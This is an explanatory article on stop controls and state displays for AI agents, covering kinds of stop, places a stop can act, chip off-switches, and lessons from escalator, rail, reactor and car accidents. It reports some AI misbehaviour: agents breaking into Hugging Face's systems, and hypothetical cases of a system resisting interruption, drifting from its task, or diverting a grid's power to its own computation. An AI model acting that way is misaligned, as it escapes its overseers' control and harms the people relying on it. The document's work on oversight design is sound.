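# Human-operated stop controls and state displays for advanced AI systems

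## What are stop controls and state displays for AI systems?

A stop control is the button, command or switch that a person uses to halt an AI system. A state display shows what the system is doing, intends to do or represents internally, for a person who may have to intervene. A car's brake pedal and speedometer play similar roles. On AI systems both are usually software, such as a "stop" key in a chat window, a scrolling list of the commands the system has run, or an administrator's page for cutting off an account. The stop control is the visible part of the halt mechanism, the chain that runs from the button to the processes, permissions or power it cuts, and pressing the button has no effect if any part of that chain fails.

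Stop controls and state displays have become a pressing subject because AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. A chatbot's wrong answer does little harm until somebody relies on it, but a system that can operate other software may cause harm directly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the examples of an AI system that liquidates an investment portfolio or erases a file system. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Advanced AI systems also have no single off switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many computers at once.

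### How an agent works

An agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it take actions through tools, over many steps. The model takes in text and produces text, a small piece at a time. The program, which engineers often call a "harness", is ordinary software that calls the model, carries out its requests and holds its access rights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own".

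Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its shared files, and an employee types, "Put the 2023 contracts in one folder and delete the duplicates." The work then goes roughly as follows.

1. The running program assembles a text, the prompt. It contains standing instructions, a description of the available tools (list a folder, open a file, move a file, delete a file) and the employee's message. The program sends the prompt to the model.
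2. The model produces a request: the name of a tool and the details it needs, for instance "list the folder Contracts".
3. The running program carries out the request on the company's drive and gets back 600 file names.
4. The program adds the names to the conversation and sends it to the model again.
5. The model produces another request, perhaps to delete "Lease_copy.pdf", and the cycle repeats. It ends when the model produces a message for the employee in place of a request: "I moved 212 contracts and removed 41 duplicates."

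The lease disappears only when the running program carries out the model's request. Before then, other software or a person can still refuse the request.

One message from a user can set off many rounds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's programming agent Codex goes through this cycle, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. An employee who waits for the closing message may therefore not learn of any of the 41 deletions until all of them are done. Codex also sends the conversation so far with every new call to the model, so the running program keeps an up-to-date record of the job. That record is the obvious source of information for a state display.

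Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or service. In the example, the running program uses them to log in to the drive, and the model never needs to receive them. Credentials limit what the agent can do. If the account can read files but not delete them, a request to delete one fails, regardless of why the model made it. Running programs can add other limits. Codex has a list of folders it may write to and rules about when to ask the user before it runs a command. But Bolin points out that these limits apply only to the command tool that Codex provides, and tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own.

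Some tools run on the AI developer's servers, where the deployer cannot refuse individual actions. When a Claude model requests a web search or runs code in Anthropic's own sandbox, Anthropic's servers carry out the request and return the result to the model, sometimes several times, before the deployer's program receives any response. By the time the deployer can show these actions to its staff, they have usually happened. Anthropic caps the number of rounds, and when the model reaches the cap, the deployer's program has to send the conversation back before the work continues.

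### What there is to see

The simplest state display is a list of the agent's requests and their results. An operator can see from it that the agent deleted "Lease_copy.pdf", but to find out why, she has to look at what happened before the request.

Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes, in ordinary words, before it answers or acts. In the filing job, it might include the sentence "These two leases have nearly the same name, so the second must be a copy". An employee who read this could spot the mistake before the model deleted the file. However, users may not get to see the whole chain of thought.

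In the Codex exchange that Bolin reproduces, for example, the model's reasoning reaches the user's computer as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which also includes an encrypted item that preserves some of the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. A display on the user's machine can use the summary but not the encrypted parts.

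Internal activations are the numbers a model computes between taking in text and producing the next piece of it. They are unlabeled and far too numerous for a person to read, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate a single property, such as whether the model represents a statement as true.

### Why the stop and the display belong together

A stop control helps only if someone notices that something is happening, understands that it is wrong, decides to halt it, and acts. For example, the filing agent might mistake signed original contracts for duplicates and delete one every two seconds. The employee who started the job may be at lunch. If she is watching the log, she may not see the error, because she asked for deletions and the log shows deletions. A colleague who spots the error may hesitate because he doesn't know whether he is allowed to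 interrupt, or whether a half-finished job would be worse than a bad one. Someone who decides immediately to stop the agent may be unable to find the right key. A failure at any one of these steps loses the contracts, even if the company has arranged the others well.

An escalator needs only a stop button. The hazard is in plain view and, as Perez observes, people need no special expertise to recognise it and no permission to press the button. But a program deleting the wrong files looks and sounds like one deleting the right ones, so someone has to build a display that shows what the program is doing.

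Designers have had names for these difficulties for decades. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) applies two of them, both from the design theorist Don Norman, to automated machinery. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling what state a system is in, and the gulf of execution is the difficulty of finding out how to make it do what one wants. A better display helps the employee who can't tell originals from copies in the log, because she faces the gulf of evaluation. It doesn't help the colleague hunting for the right key, who faces the gulf of execution.

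An affordance, as used here, is what a control shows can be done with it. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for the actions that an environment makes possible for a living creature, and Norman applied it to design, where he said a control should make its use visible. Goedicke and colleagues also cite William Gaver's distinction between perceptible, hidden and false affordances. All three occur in software. A keyboard shortcut that halts an agent is a hidden affordance if no label on the screen mentions it. A key marked "Stop" that closes the chat window while the program keeps deleting is a false affordance, and probably the worst of the three, because the person who presses it believes the program has stopped.

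Feedback is a system's response to a person's action, which lets her see whether the action worked. Even a perfect stop button needs a display for this reason. Somebody who has pressed "Stop" needs to know that the deletions have ended, and a button that changes colour shows only that the computer registered the click. Designers also use the term feedforward for a sign, given beforehand, of what an action will do. The message "Stopping now will leave 90 files unsorted" would have helped the hesitant colleague. Goedicke and colleagues note that touchscreens put the input in one place and the feedback in another, which adds to mental load and slows reactions. They would prefer to combine the two in one physical part, such as a switch that moves by itself when the automation changes state, but so far they have only early prototypes.

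### Who the operator is

The operator is the person who watches a system and can stop it. An AI agent's operator may be any of three people, who usually work in different places and see different things.

The user is the person who gave the agent its task, here the employee with the contracts. She knows best what the result should look like, but she sees only as much of the work as the running program displays on her screen.

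The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, and its operator is typically an administrator or a member of the security staff. This person may never have seen the contracts but controls the accounts through which the agent reaches them. The software company Salesforce sells a stop tool under its MuleSoft brand. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and that the tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

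At the developer, the company that trained the model, the operator is an engineer. At OpenAI, for example, an AI monitor reads agents' chains of thought and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. According to Axios, the responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Developers can also access data that the other two normally cannot, including the activations of models that run on their own servers, but they know much less about what a customer wanted done with a particular folder.

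The person who understands the problem is therefore often not the one who can stop it. Perez treats this division of control among many actors as one of the main difficulties with agents, along with the possibility that stopping an activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere.

### Turing and Wiener on switching machines off

The idea of controlling a thinking machine through its power supply is about as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing mentioned it on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, in a talk whose text survives but whose recording does not (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, was explaining why people dislike the thought of intelligent machines. He said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments",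 we would feel greatly humbled as a species. His point was about human pride, and he neither proposed an off switch nor discussed whether one would work. More relevant to state displays, he also said that people can give a machine orders without knowing what the consequences will be, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination.

Nine years later Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, made the problem his main subject. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with checkers programs that learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that such techniques deprive designers and operators of an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. The machine is also faster than they are, so they may react too slowly to stop it, like a driver who hits a wall even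 though the brakes work.

Wiener then gave an argument, still a good one, for joining the stop control to the state display. He wrote that being able to change the machine's course is not enough, because we may lack the information we need to consider doing so. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs, even though his muscles may be sound. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The owner had a working switch and enough time to use it, but he did not know how many bottles were unsold.

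People remember the article for a warning near its end about a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to have the data in time. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really desire. He wrote as though the speed were fixed, but an agent's speed is partly a design choice, since the program running it can wait before carrying out a request, which makes the agent slower. Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. For Perez, the real novelty of agents is that a capable system might act strategically against an attempt to interrupt it.

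Stop controls and state displays raise practical questions about where in an agent's workings a stop can take effect, what a display can accurately show, how the control should respond when a person uses it, and whether people can use either in time. Broader questions are whether a capable AI system would let people switch it off, whether developers should build in shutdown at all, and who may order a stop.

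## What does stopping an AI system involve, and where can the stop act?

Suppose a company's accounts department gives an agent 100 supplier invoices to pay. The agent starts two other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the job. One checks the remaining invoices against purchase orders, and the other emails the suppliers to say their money is on its way. The agent has sent 40 payments and has just sent the bank its request for the 41st when a clerk sees that some account numbers look wrong and presses "Stop".

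What happens next depends on what the designers of the button meant by the word. They could have meant at least seven things.

| Kind of stop | What it does | What it leaves behind in the payments job |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel one action | The running program refuses a single request | The 42nd payment does not go out, but the agent moves on to the 43rd |
| Pause | The program holds every new request and keeps its place in the job | 59 payments wait and the 41st is in doubt; the sub-agents carry on unless the pause covers them too |
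| Throttle | The program carries out fewer requests per minute | Payments to wrong accounts continue, but the clerk has more time to find them |
| Hand over control | The clerk sends or refuses the remaining payments herself | The emailing sub-agent may still be working from the old list |
| End the task | The program closes the job and gives up its place | 59 invoices stay unpaid, and a careless restart from the first invoice would pay 40 suppliers twice |
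| Undo the effects | Software or staff reverse what the agent has done | The bank may return payments it has not yet settled, but suppliers have already read the emails |
| Withdraw the model | The developer stops the model answering any user | No agent anywhere gets a new request from this model, but requests already with a running program can still go through |

The 41st payment causes trouble under almost every kind of stop. The program has sent the request and is waiting for the bank's answer, so nobody in the company knows whether the money has gone. If the stop shuts the program down at that moment, it won't be running to record the answer when it arrives. A colleague who assumes the payment failed and sends it again may pay the supplier twice.

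Each sub-agent may run as a separate program, with its own conversation and its own access to company accounts. A button that halts only the main agent still lets the second sub-agent promise money to suppliers the company no longer intends to pay that day. The stop has to reach everything the agent has started, which is possible only if the running program keeps a list.

Undoing an action usually means taking a second one. The bank may be able to recall a payment before it settles, but after that the company has to ask the recipient for its money back. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks" for agents, which group related actions so that software can reverse them together. This suits files and database entries, because a computer can keep their earlier versions. Once an email has been sent, the software can do little more than help the company send a follow-up.

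Withdrawing a model stops far more than one job. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and that Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. A developer that can't identify which users to cut off has to cut off all of them, including companies whose agents are partway through processing invoices.

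### Stop categories for machines

Engineers already classify stops for industrial machinery by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which the manufacturer Universal Robots explains in *Stop Categories*.

A category 0 stop removes the power at once. Each joint of a robot arm then brakes as fast as it can, and according to Universal Robots' *Glossary* the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path by leaving the motors powered until the machine has come to a controlled halt, and then removes the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards, so the machine is ready to move again. The equipment maker Schneider Electric notes that a risk assessment of the machine determines which category it needs. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories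 0 and 1 are suitable for shutting a machine down when there is danger, whereas category 2 is only for changing operating modes.

Agents have fairly close equivalents to these stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the deployer kills the running program and both sub-agents and revokes their credentials in the same instant, whatever they are doing. This leaves it unclear whether the 41st payment went through and may cut off the log before its last entry. In a category 1 stop, the running program refuses new requests from the model, waits for the bank's answer, records it, does the same for the sub-agents and only then shuts everything down. A category 2 stop resembles a pause, in which the program, the conversation and the credentials remain ready for use.

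wenglor's rule about danger carries over well. An agent on pause that still holds working credentials for the company's bank account can pay again as soon as somebody, or some automatic restart, sets it going. The clerk who suspects fraud should want category 0 or 1. Category 1 is better if the bank answers within a few seconds, provided that the running program manages the winding-down by itself. If the program instead asks the model to finish tidily, the model gets to choose several more actions at exactly the moment when the clerk has stopped trusting its choices.

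Cutting power to a robot's motors prevents it from doing anything more to the people around it. An AI agent, however, has no single part that can be cut off in the same way, and much of its work takes effect on computers that belong to somebody else.

### What counts as a safe state

A halted system is in a safe state when neither it nor whatever it was acting on does further harm. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt in a safe state, but Perez points out that the Act never defines the term. He adds that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on where the stop acted and what it preserved.

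For the payments job, a reasonable definition would have four parts:

- No program connected with the job can send a payment or an email.
- The company has a list of all 100 invoices that shows each as paid, unpaid or unknown, and someone is asking the bank about the unknown ones.
- The logs and the original instructions are still there, so that staff can find out where the wrong account numbers came from.
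- Somebody has told the suppliers who received a false promise.

The stop button can bring about only the first of these directly. The others need preparation beforehand or work afterwards.

A safe state may also be temporary. Leaving invoices unpaid for an afternoon does no harm, but suppliers will start to charge interest after a few weeks. If the 100 payments had been wages due that evening, the company would need another way to pay them before it could call the halted system safe.

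Stopping some machines can itself be dangerous. Perez sorts stops into four paradigms, and only the simplest, the escalator, is generally safe to halt at once. The second is the process plant. A chemical reactor controls heat, pressure and reactive material while it runs, and an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. The third is the railway. A passenger who pulls the alarm knows about the danger in her own carriage, but the driver and the controllers have to account for the trains behind, so the stop depends on communication between people who each know part of the situation.

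Perez's fourth paradigm is agentic AI, where control is divided and the system may resist being stopped. A stop may also have to follow a sequence, as in the plant, and reach many places, as on the railway. Perez does not simply rank the four paradigms, since a railway stop and a plant shutdown are difficult in different ways. The payments job shows both difficulties on a small scale. If the deployer revokes the credentials first, the program can no longer check the status of payment 41 with the bank. If the deployer stops the main agent first, the emails continue.

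### Intervention and emergency stop

The clerk has seen a few odd account numbers and is not sure anything is wrong. If pressing "Stop" would end the whole job and leave her department spending the afternoon working out where to restart, she may well decide to let the job run.

Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, discusses automated systems in general and argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop because it can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. Instead, they put up with the system's behaviour or invent workarounds in the procedures around it. He proposes intervention as a third option, which changes the behaviour of an automated process for a limited time or a single case while the system stays active in the background and can resume immediately.

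Herrmann's main example is the brake assistant in trucks, which is designed to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins a motorway close in front of a truck, the assistant may brake when the driver does not want it to. Some drivers switch it off near slip roads and occasionally forget to switch it back on. He proposes an intervention button that suspends the assistant for a preset time and then signals that the assistant is working again.

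Herrmann arranges interventions in six levels, by how much planning they demand of the user. At level 1 the user interrupts the system and lets it resume, as when a driver halts a self-parking car until some children have passed. At level 2 she takes over the controls herself, and at level 3 she temporarily changes the data or rules that the system follows. The clerk, for example, could hold every payment to an account number that has changed in the past month and let the rest go through. At level 4 the user experiments with a setting to see what happens. Level 5 covers changes to future cases, and level 6 covers several processes that affect one another, so an agent with two sub-agents belongs roughly at level 6. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions and did not test them on users. He also did not measure how often people avoid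 an emergency stop because of the restart, but the idea is plausible and designers can take it into account with little effort.

Automatic resumption suits the truck because the truck is safer with the assistant on. It would be a poor choice for the payments agent. If the clerk suspends the job for ten minutes and spends fifteen looking for her manager, the agent will have started paying again before she gets back. When the automated activity is itself the hazard, the system should stay stopped until a person releases it.

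Handing over control also takes time and effort. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers the transfer of control between an AI system and a person or other outside agent. It advises designers to estimate the burden of a transfer, and recommends that transfers take reasonable time and effort and interrupt both sides as little as possible. It also warns of uncertainty on both sides. In the payments job, the clerk who takes over does not know whether payment 41 has been sent, and the sub-agents may have no sign that a person is now sending the money. ISO/IEC advises developers to test whether control works in practice, but leaves open who should be in charge of it.

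A system can have all these stops and interventions and still lack interruptibility. Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect or stop the system at any point, and that the system cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Preventing tampering is the harder part, and the usual solution is to put the stop outside the model's reasoning, in software with privileges that the agent does not have. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for example, recommends running kill switches in a separate layer that the agent cannot reach. Huawei's security policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents to disable the "back" key or the function that ends a program.

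Deployers then have to decide how serious a problem must be before each kind of stop applies. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework arranges the responses as a "containment ladder". The lower rungs limit how often an agent can use its tools and isolate sensitive resources from it, and the top rung is a kill switch that the agent cannot recover from. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects. That may be the deployer, the company whose platform the deployer rents, or both.

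### Where a stop can act

A stop can act at eight places, which are often controlled by people at different companies. In the table, "the model's cooperation" means that the stop works only if the model complies.

| Place | Who controls it | How fast it works | What else it halts | Needs the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The user | When the model next receives the user's message | Nothing | Yes |
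| The running program | The user or the deployer | Before the next action, if the program checks for a stop | Usually only this job | No |
| Credentials | The deployer, or the service that issued them | At once, if the service checks them for every request | Every other program that shares them | No |
| Connected services | The companies that run them, such as the bank | At once for an automatic block, later if staff have to decide | Other activity on the same account | No |
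| The host machine | The deployer or a cloud company | As soon as the machine shuts down | Every other program on the machine | No |
| The data centre that runs the model | The developer or a cloud company | Quickly, once somebody decides to act | Possibly every customer of the model | No |
| The chip | A manufacturer or regulator, if anyone builds the mechanism | When the chip's current licence runs out, perhaps after days | All work on the chip | No |
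| The power supply | The data centre or the electricity company | At once, unless backup power takes over | Everything on the circuit | No |

Typing "stop" into the conversation is the most natural way for a user to stop an AI system, but it is also the least reliable. The model does not see the message until the running program sends it, and by then the program may have carried out several more requests. The model must also interpret the message correctly and comply, and a capable model might not. A stop button should therefore act on the running program, which can refuse the model's next request, whatever it is.

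Even so, Perez notes that somebody can restart the program on another server. Cutting off one tool has a similar weakness, because the program may retry or use a different tool for the same purpose. If the payments agent can reach the bank account and a company credit card, the deployer has to revoke both sets of credentials. Some services also issue a temporary pass when a program logs in and accept it until it expires, so revoking the password does not end the current session.

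Of the places in the table, only connected services can stop actions that an agent has already started. The bank can refuse to complete payments it has not yet settled, even after the agent, the program and the credentials are gone. A connected service can also stop an agent without knowing whose it is. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later, so until then the company with the most control over the agents did not know it had anything to stop. Perez also mentions a place missing from his own list of sites, the shared channel through which the agents communicated with one another.

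The program and the model usually run on servers that belong to different companies. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to its other users. If the model is stopped instead, the program keeps running and may still carry out requests it has already received. For example, if the payments program had received ten payment requests from the model in a single reply, the payments might still go out after Anthropic or OpenAI switched off the model.

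Companies that rent out computing power can suspend an account, restrict a customer's access to AI chips or refuse to run a particular model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this approach as usable today, unlike most of the hardware controls it surveys. The approach's main weakness is that the customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules. It also doesn't affect machines the customer owns.

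Cutting the power, which Turing mentioned on the radio in 1951, stops only the equipment on that supply. Perez warns that it may also destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need, while leaving in place the messages, orders and database changes the agent has already made elsewhere. For the payments job, it would be close to the worst choice, because the company would lose its record of the 40 payments and get none of the money back.

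### Off-switches in chips

Large AI models run on specialised processors that few companies design, and several researchers have proposed building a stop into these processors. They are mainly concerned about the unauthorised use of processors in large numbers, for example by someone who has smuggled them past export controls.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the American think tank CNAS, proposes "operating licences" for AI chips in data centres. Each chip would contain a security module that lets the chip work only with a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Many chips already have much of the necessary technology. But commercial versions of it seldom withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to secure them adequately.

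A quicker route is to use firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argued that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they had certain common security features, which Nvidia's widely used H100 appeared to have. Firmware-based licensing remains open to physical attack. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extends the idea into a "pause button" for governments. A national regulator or treaty body would grant each chip a quota of computation and could refuse to renew it. The paper identifies forged licences as one of the risks.

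*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that should be much harder to defeat. It puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip, and each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs to work.

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to perform its operation.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises its use.
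3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up part of the allowance, and when it reaches zero the block stops working until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents an owner from using an old licence twice. The arrangement is a dead man's switch, which stops the machine unless somebody keeps renewing permission. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip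 like the H100.

The largest obstacle is time, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones. Even if the leading chip designers agreed to the switch tomorrow, most of the world's AI chips would lack it for a long time. The licensing system would also create new dangers. Anyone who stole the secret key could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together and keep backups in different places. Faults in the blocks could also stop legitimate users from working.

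A dead man's switch is also slow. A chip with a fresh licence runs until it has used its allowance, and Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that a broken network connection does not shut down a lawful data centre. Shorter licences would allow a faster stop but make such shutdowns more likely. The basic design also cannot distinguish one computation from another, and Petrie leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future work. Until those exist, withholding a licence stops everything on the chip, which might help a government halt a large training project but is of no use to a clerk with 59 invoices left. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described controls embedded in hardware as largely theoretical.

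### Models that anyone can download

Most of these stops depend on the developer or a cloud company running the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers produced by training) and run the model on their own machine. That person then controls the conversation, the running program and the host.

A person who runs an agent on a downloaded model can stop it by unplugging her computer. Stopping it is harder if she does not want to or does not know that she should. The developer has no server to switch off or account to suspend, and removing the download from its website does not remove existing copies. If she rents machines from a cloud company, that company can act. Otherwise, the services her agent tries to use can block it, or her electricity can be cut off.

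Off-switches in chips could in principle cover this case, because they do not depend on who owns the model, but they would miss much of it. They would work only in new chips, and old chips would keep running. Petrie also set out to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips at a time, but running a downloaded model may take only a handful.

### Six ways a stop fails

Perez describes six scenarios in which a stop fails, drawn from research and documented incidents. In two of them, the control is too slow or out of reach. In one, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. A faster button would hardly help her, but a program that automatically held large sales for a few minutes would. In the other, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a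 child who has no account with the system and so needs a knob on the oven to turn it off.

Stopping may also come too late to prevent the damage. Perez imagines an agent that manages a country's electricity and diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take several days to regain capacity, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. The remedy is a water reserve, which designers of stop controls cannot provide.

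Two further scenarios concern the evidence for stopping a system. In the more ordinary one, an assistant drifts away from its task through steps that each look reasonable, so nobody ever has a particular reason to press the button. A log that shows each action separately will not reveal the drift. In the other, the most speculative of the six, a system with aims of its own gets past a safeguard and uses a dangerous capability to cause a catastrophe. Perez worries that proof of such a danger may become scarcer as the stakes rise, and that the system may resist interruption.

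In the last scenario, the stop is within reach, the danger is visible and the rules are clear. A pilot on an unstable approach is supposed to abandon the landing and go around, but crews do so in only about 3% of cases, according to the aviation study that Perez cites.

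## What have accidents with other machines shown about stop buttons and indicators?

### The button at Davis station

Bystanders, like pilots, sometimes leave a working stop unused. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, outside Boston. The steps caught his coat, which tightened around his neck. Braddish reports in *Escalator accident* that more than a dozen commuters walked past. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), two people briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the emergency stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, more than 20 minutes after the fall, and McCluskey died ten days later.

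The transit authority inspected the escalator afterwards and found no fault. Anyone may press its red "STOP" button. Nobody has established why the riders didn't. Perez points out that some of them were willing to intervene, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. The riders may not have noticed the button or thought of it.

A second accident fits that guess. In July 2026 the same escalator caught the clothing of another rider, who hurt her hand, and the person ahead of her pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes and notes that the authority had by then run a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. But with only two accidents, we can't separate the effects of the campaign, the news coverage and the luck of having someone close by.

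Washington's transit authority chose not to publicize the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them. An emergency stop is abrupt enough to make riders fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. The City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, by contrast, advises people in *Escalator Safety* (2026) to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator.

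The clerk whose agent is paying the wrong accounts would have even fewer signs of trouble than the riders at Davis station had. If people overlook a marked button during a visible emergency, a designer shouldn't expect them to find an unfamiliar key the first time they need it. Everyone who may have to stop an agent should have practised doing so. Washington's reason for hiding the button is also weaker for software, because a mistaken press does little harm if the pause loses no work.

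### Machines that are dangerous to halt

Pressing the stop button at Davis station would have been right, but a badly designed emergency stop at a nuclear or chemical plant can make matters worse.

The best-known example is Chernobyl, where on 26 April 1986 operators pressed a button meant to shut down the reactor by inserting all its control rods. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. As the rods went in, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the nuclear reaction there. The reactor was already unstable, and within seconds its power surged and it exploded. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers concluded in 1992 that the attempted shutdown may well have been the decisive factor.

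Process plants deal with this danger by planning the shutdown in advance. Perez describes several layers of protection, starting with an operator who responds to an alarm. If a measurement such as pressure then crosses a set limit, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment are there in case the automatic system fails. Engineers commonly design the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards the safe state.

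Most software is easier to halt, because it isn't keeping heat or pressure under control. An agent that sorts files can stop safely between any two files. An agent that controls a building's cooling is more like the plant, and its designers need to decide what will take over when it stops before they give anyone a stop button.

A stopped machine may also need some part of it to keep running in order to stay safe. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it depended partly on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. The locomotive later caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway had instructed. The air pressure leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning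 the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters stopped the part that was visibly dangerous, but that part also kept the train in place. Similarly, a company might shut down an agent that was behaving oddly and then discover that it had been renewing a block on a suspicious bank account. Before anyone shuts a system down, they need to know what depends on it, and that list is much easier to write before an emergency.

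### Stopping one train among many

A train stopped on the line is an obstacle to the next one. Perez quotes the rules that London's Metropolitan Railway issued in 1898 for a halted train. The guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip detonators, small explosive charges, to the rail at set distances, where the wheels of an approaching train would set them off. A driver who heard the explosion had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

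That last rule suits agents well. A sub-agent that loses contact with the program that started it should send no more emails until contact returns, because somebody may have halted the job. Brief network faults will also interrupt legitimate work, but that seems acceptable for most office jobs.

Passengers can also raise the alarm, but things can go wrong even after it works, as they did at Holland Park station in London on 25 August 2013. Smoke and a smell of burning entered an Underground train as it was leaving the station. A passenger operated the alarm, which applied the emergency brakes, according to BBC News' *'Potential for injuries' in Tube evacuation*. The train stopped partly in the tunnel, and more passengers operated alarms. The doors stayed shut for about four minutes. During that time around 13 people, including children, climbed out through the doors at the ends of the carriages,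 according to Paradies (2014) in *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned*.

In the Holland Park evacuation, passengers climbed out of a train after an overheating motor produced smoke. Thornley (2014), in *Investigators Recommend Changes After Holland Park Evacuation*, reports that there was virtually no risk of fire. The danger came from climbing out. Britain's rail accident investigators found that the passengers had "perceived little or no response" to the alarm. The train had stopped, but nobody told the passengers that the alarm had reached the driver or what would happen next.

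The investigators recommended a design review of the alarm. London Underground carried one out and proposed no further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*. Ten years later, smoke entered a train leaving Clapham Common station, an alarm stopped it, and the doors again stayed closed. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) reports that about 100 of the estimated 500 passengers got themselves out. The Underground had used Holland Park as a staff training example for some years but had since dropped it from the syllabus, according to Railway Gazette.

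People who get no response from a stop control look for another way to end the danger, and the second way may be worse. A clerk who presses "Stop" and still sees payments appearing on her screen might unplug the computer. That wouldn't stop the program, which runs on a server elsewhere, and the late entries are only the bank's replies to requests sent before she pressed "Stop". A message such as "No new payments. Waiting for the bank to confirm one" would give her a reason to wait. She may be more patient than the passengers because she is in no physical danger, but she has no driver to ask.

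### A start button with a three-second hold

On 28 August 2009, an off-duty highway patrol officer was driving three family members near San Diego in a Lexus ES 350, made by Toyota, that a dealer had lent him. The accelerator jammed, and the car reached more than 100 miles an hour while a passenger told an emergency operator that it had no brakes. All four people died. Investigators concluded that a floor mat made for a different model had trapped the pedal.

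The Lexus had a start button in place of an ignition key. A short press turned off the engine when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold the button for three seconds when the car was moving. Nobody knows whether the officer tried the button, so the three-second hold is not a proven cause of the deaths. It was still a poor design for a runaway car, because a frightened driver is likely to jab at the button several times, each time too briefly to turn off the engine.

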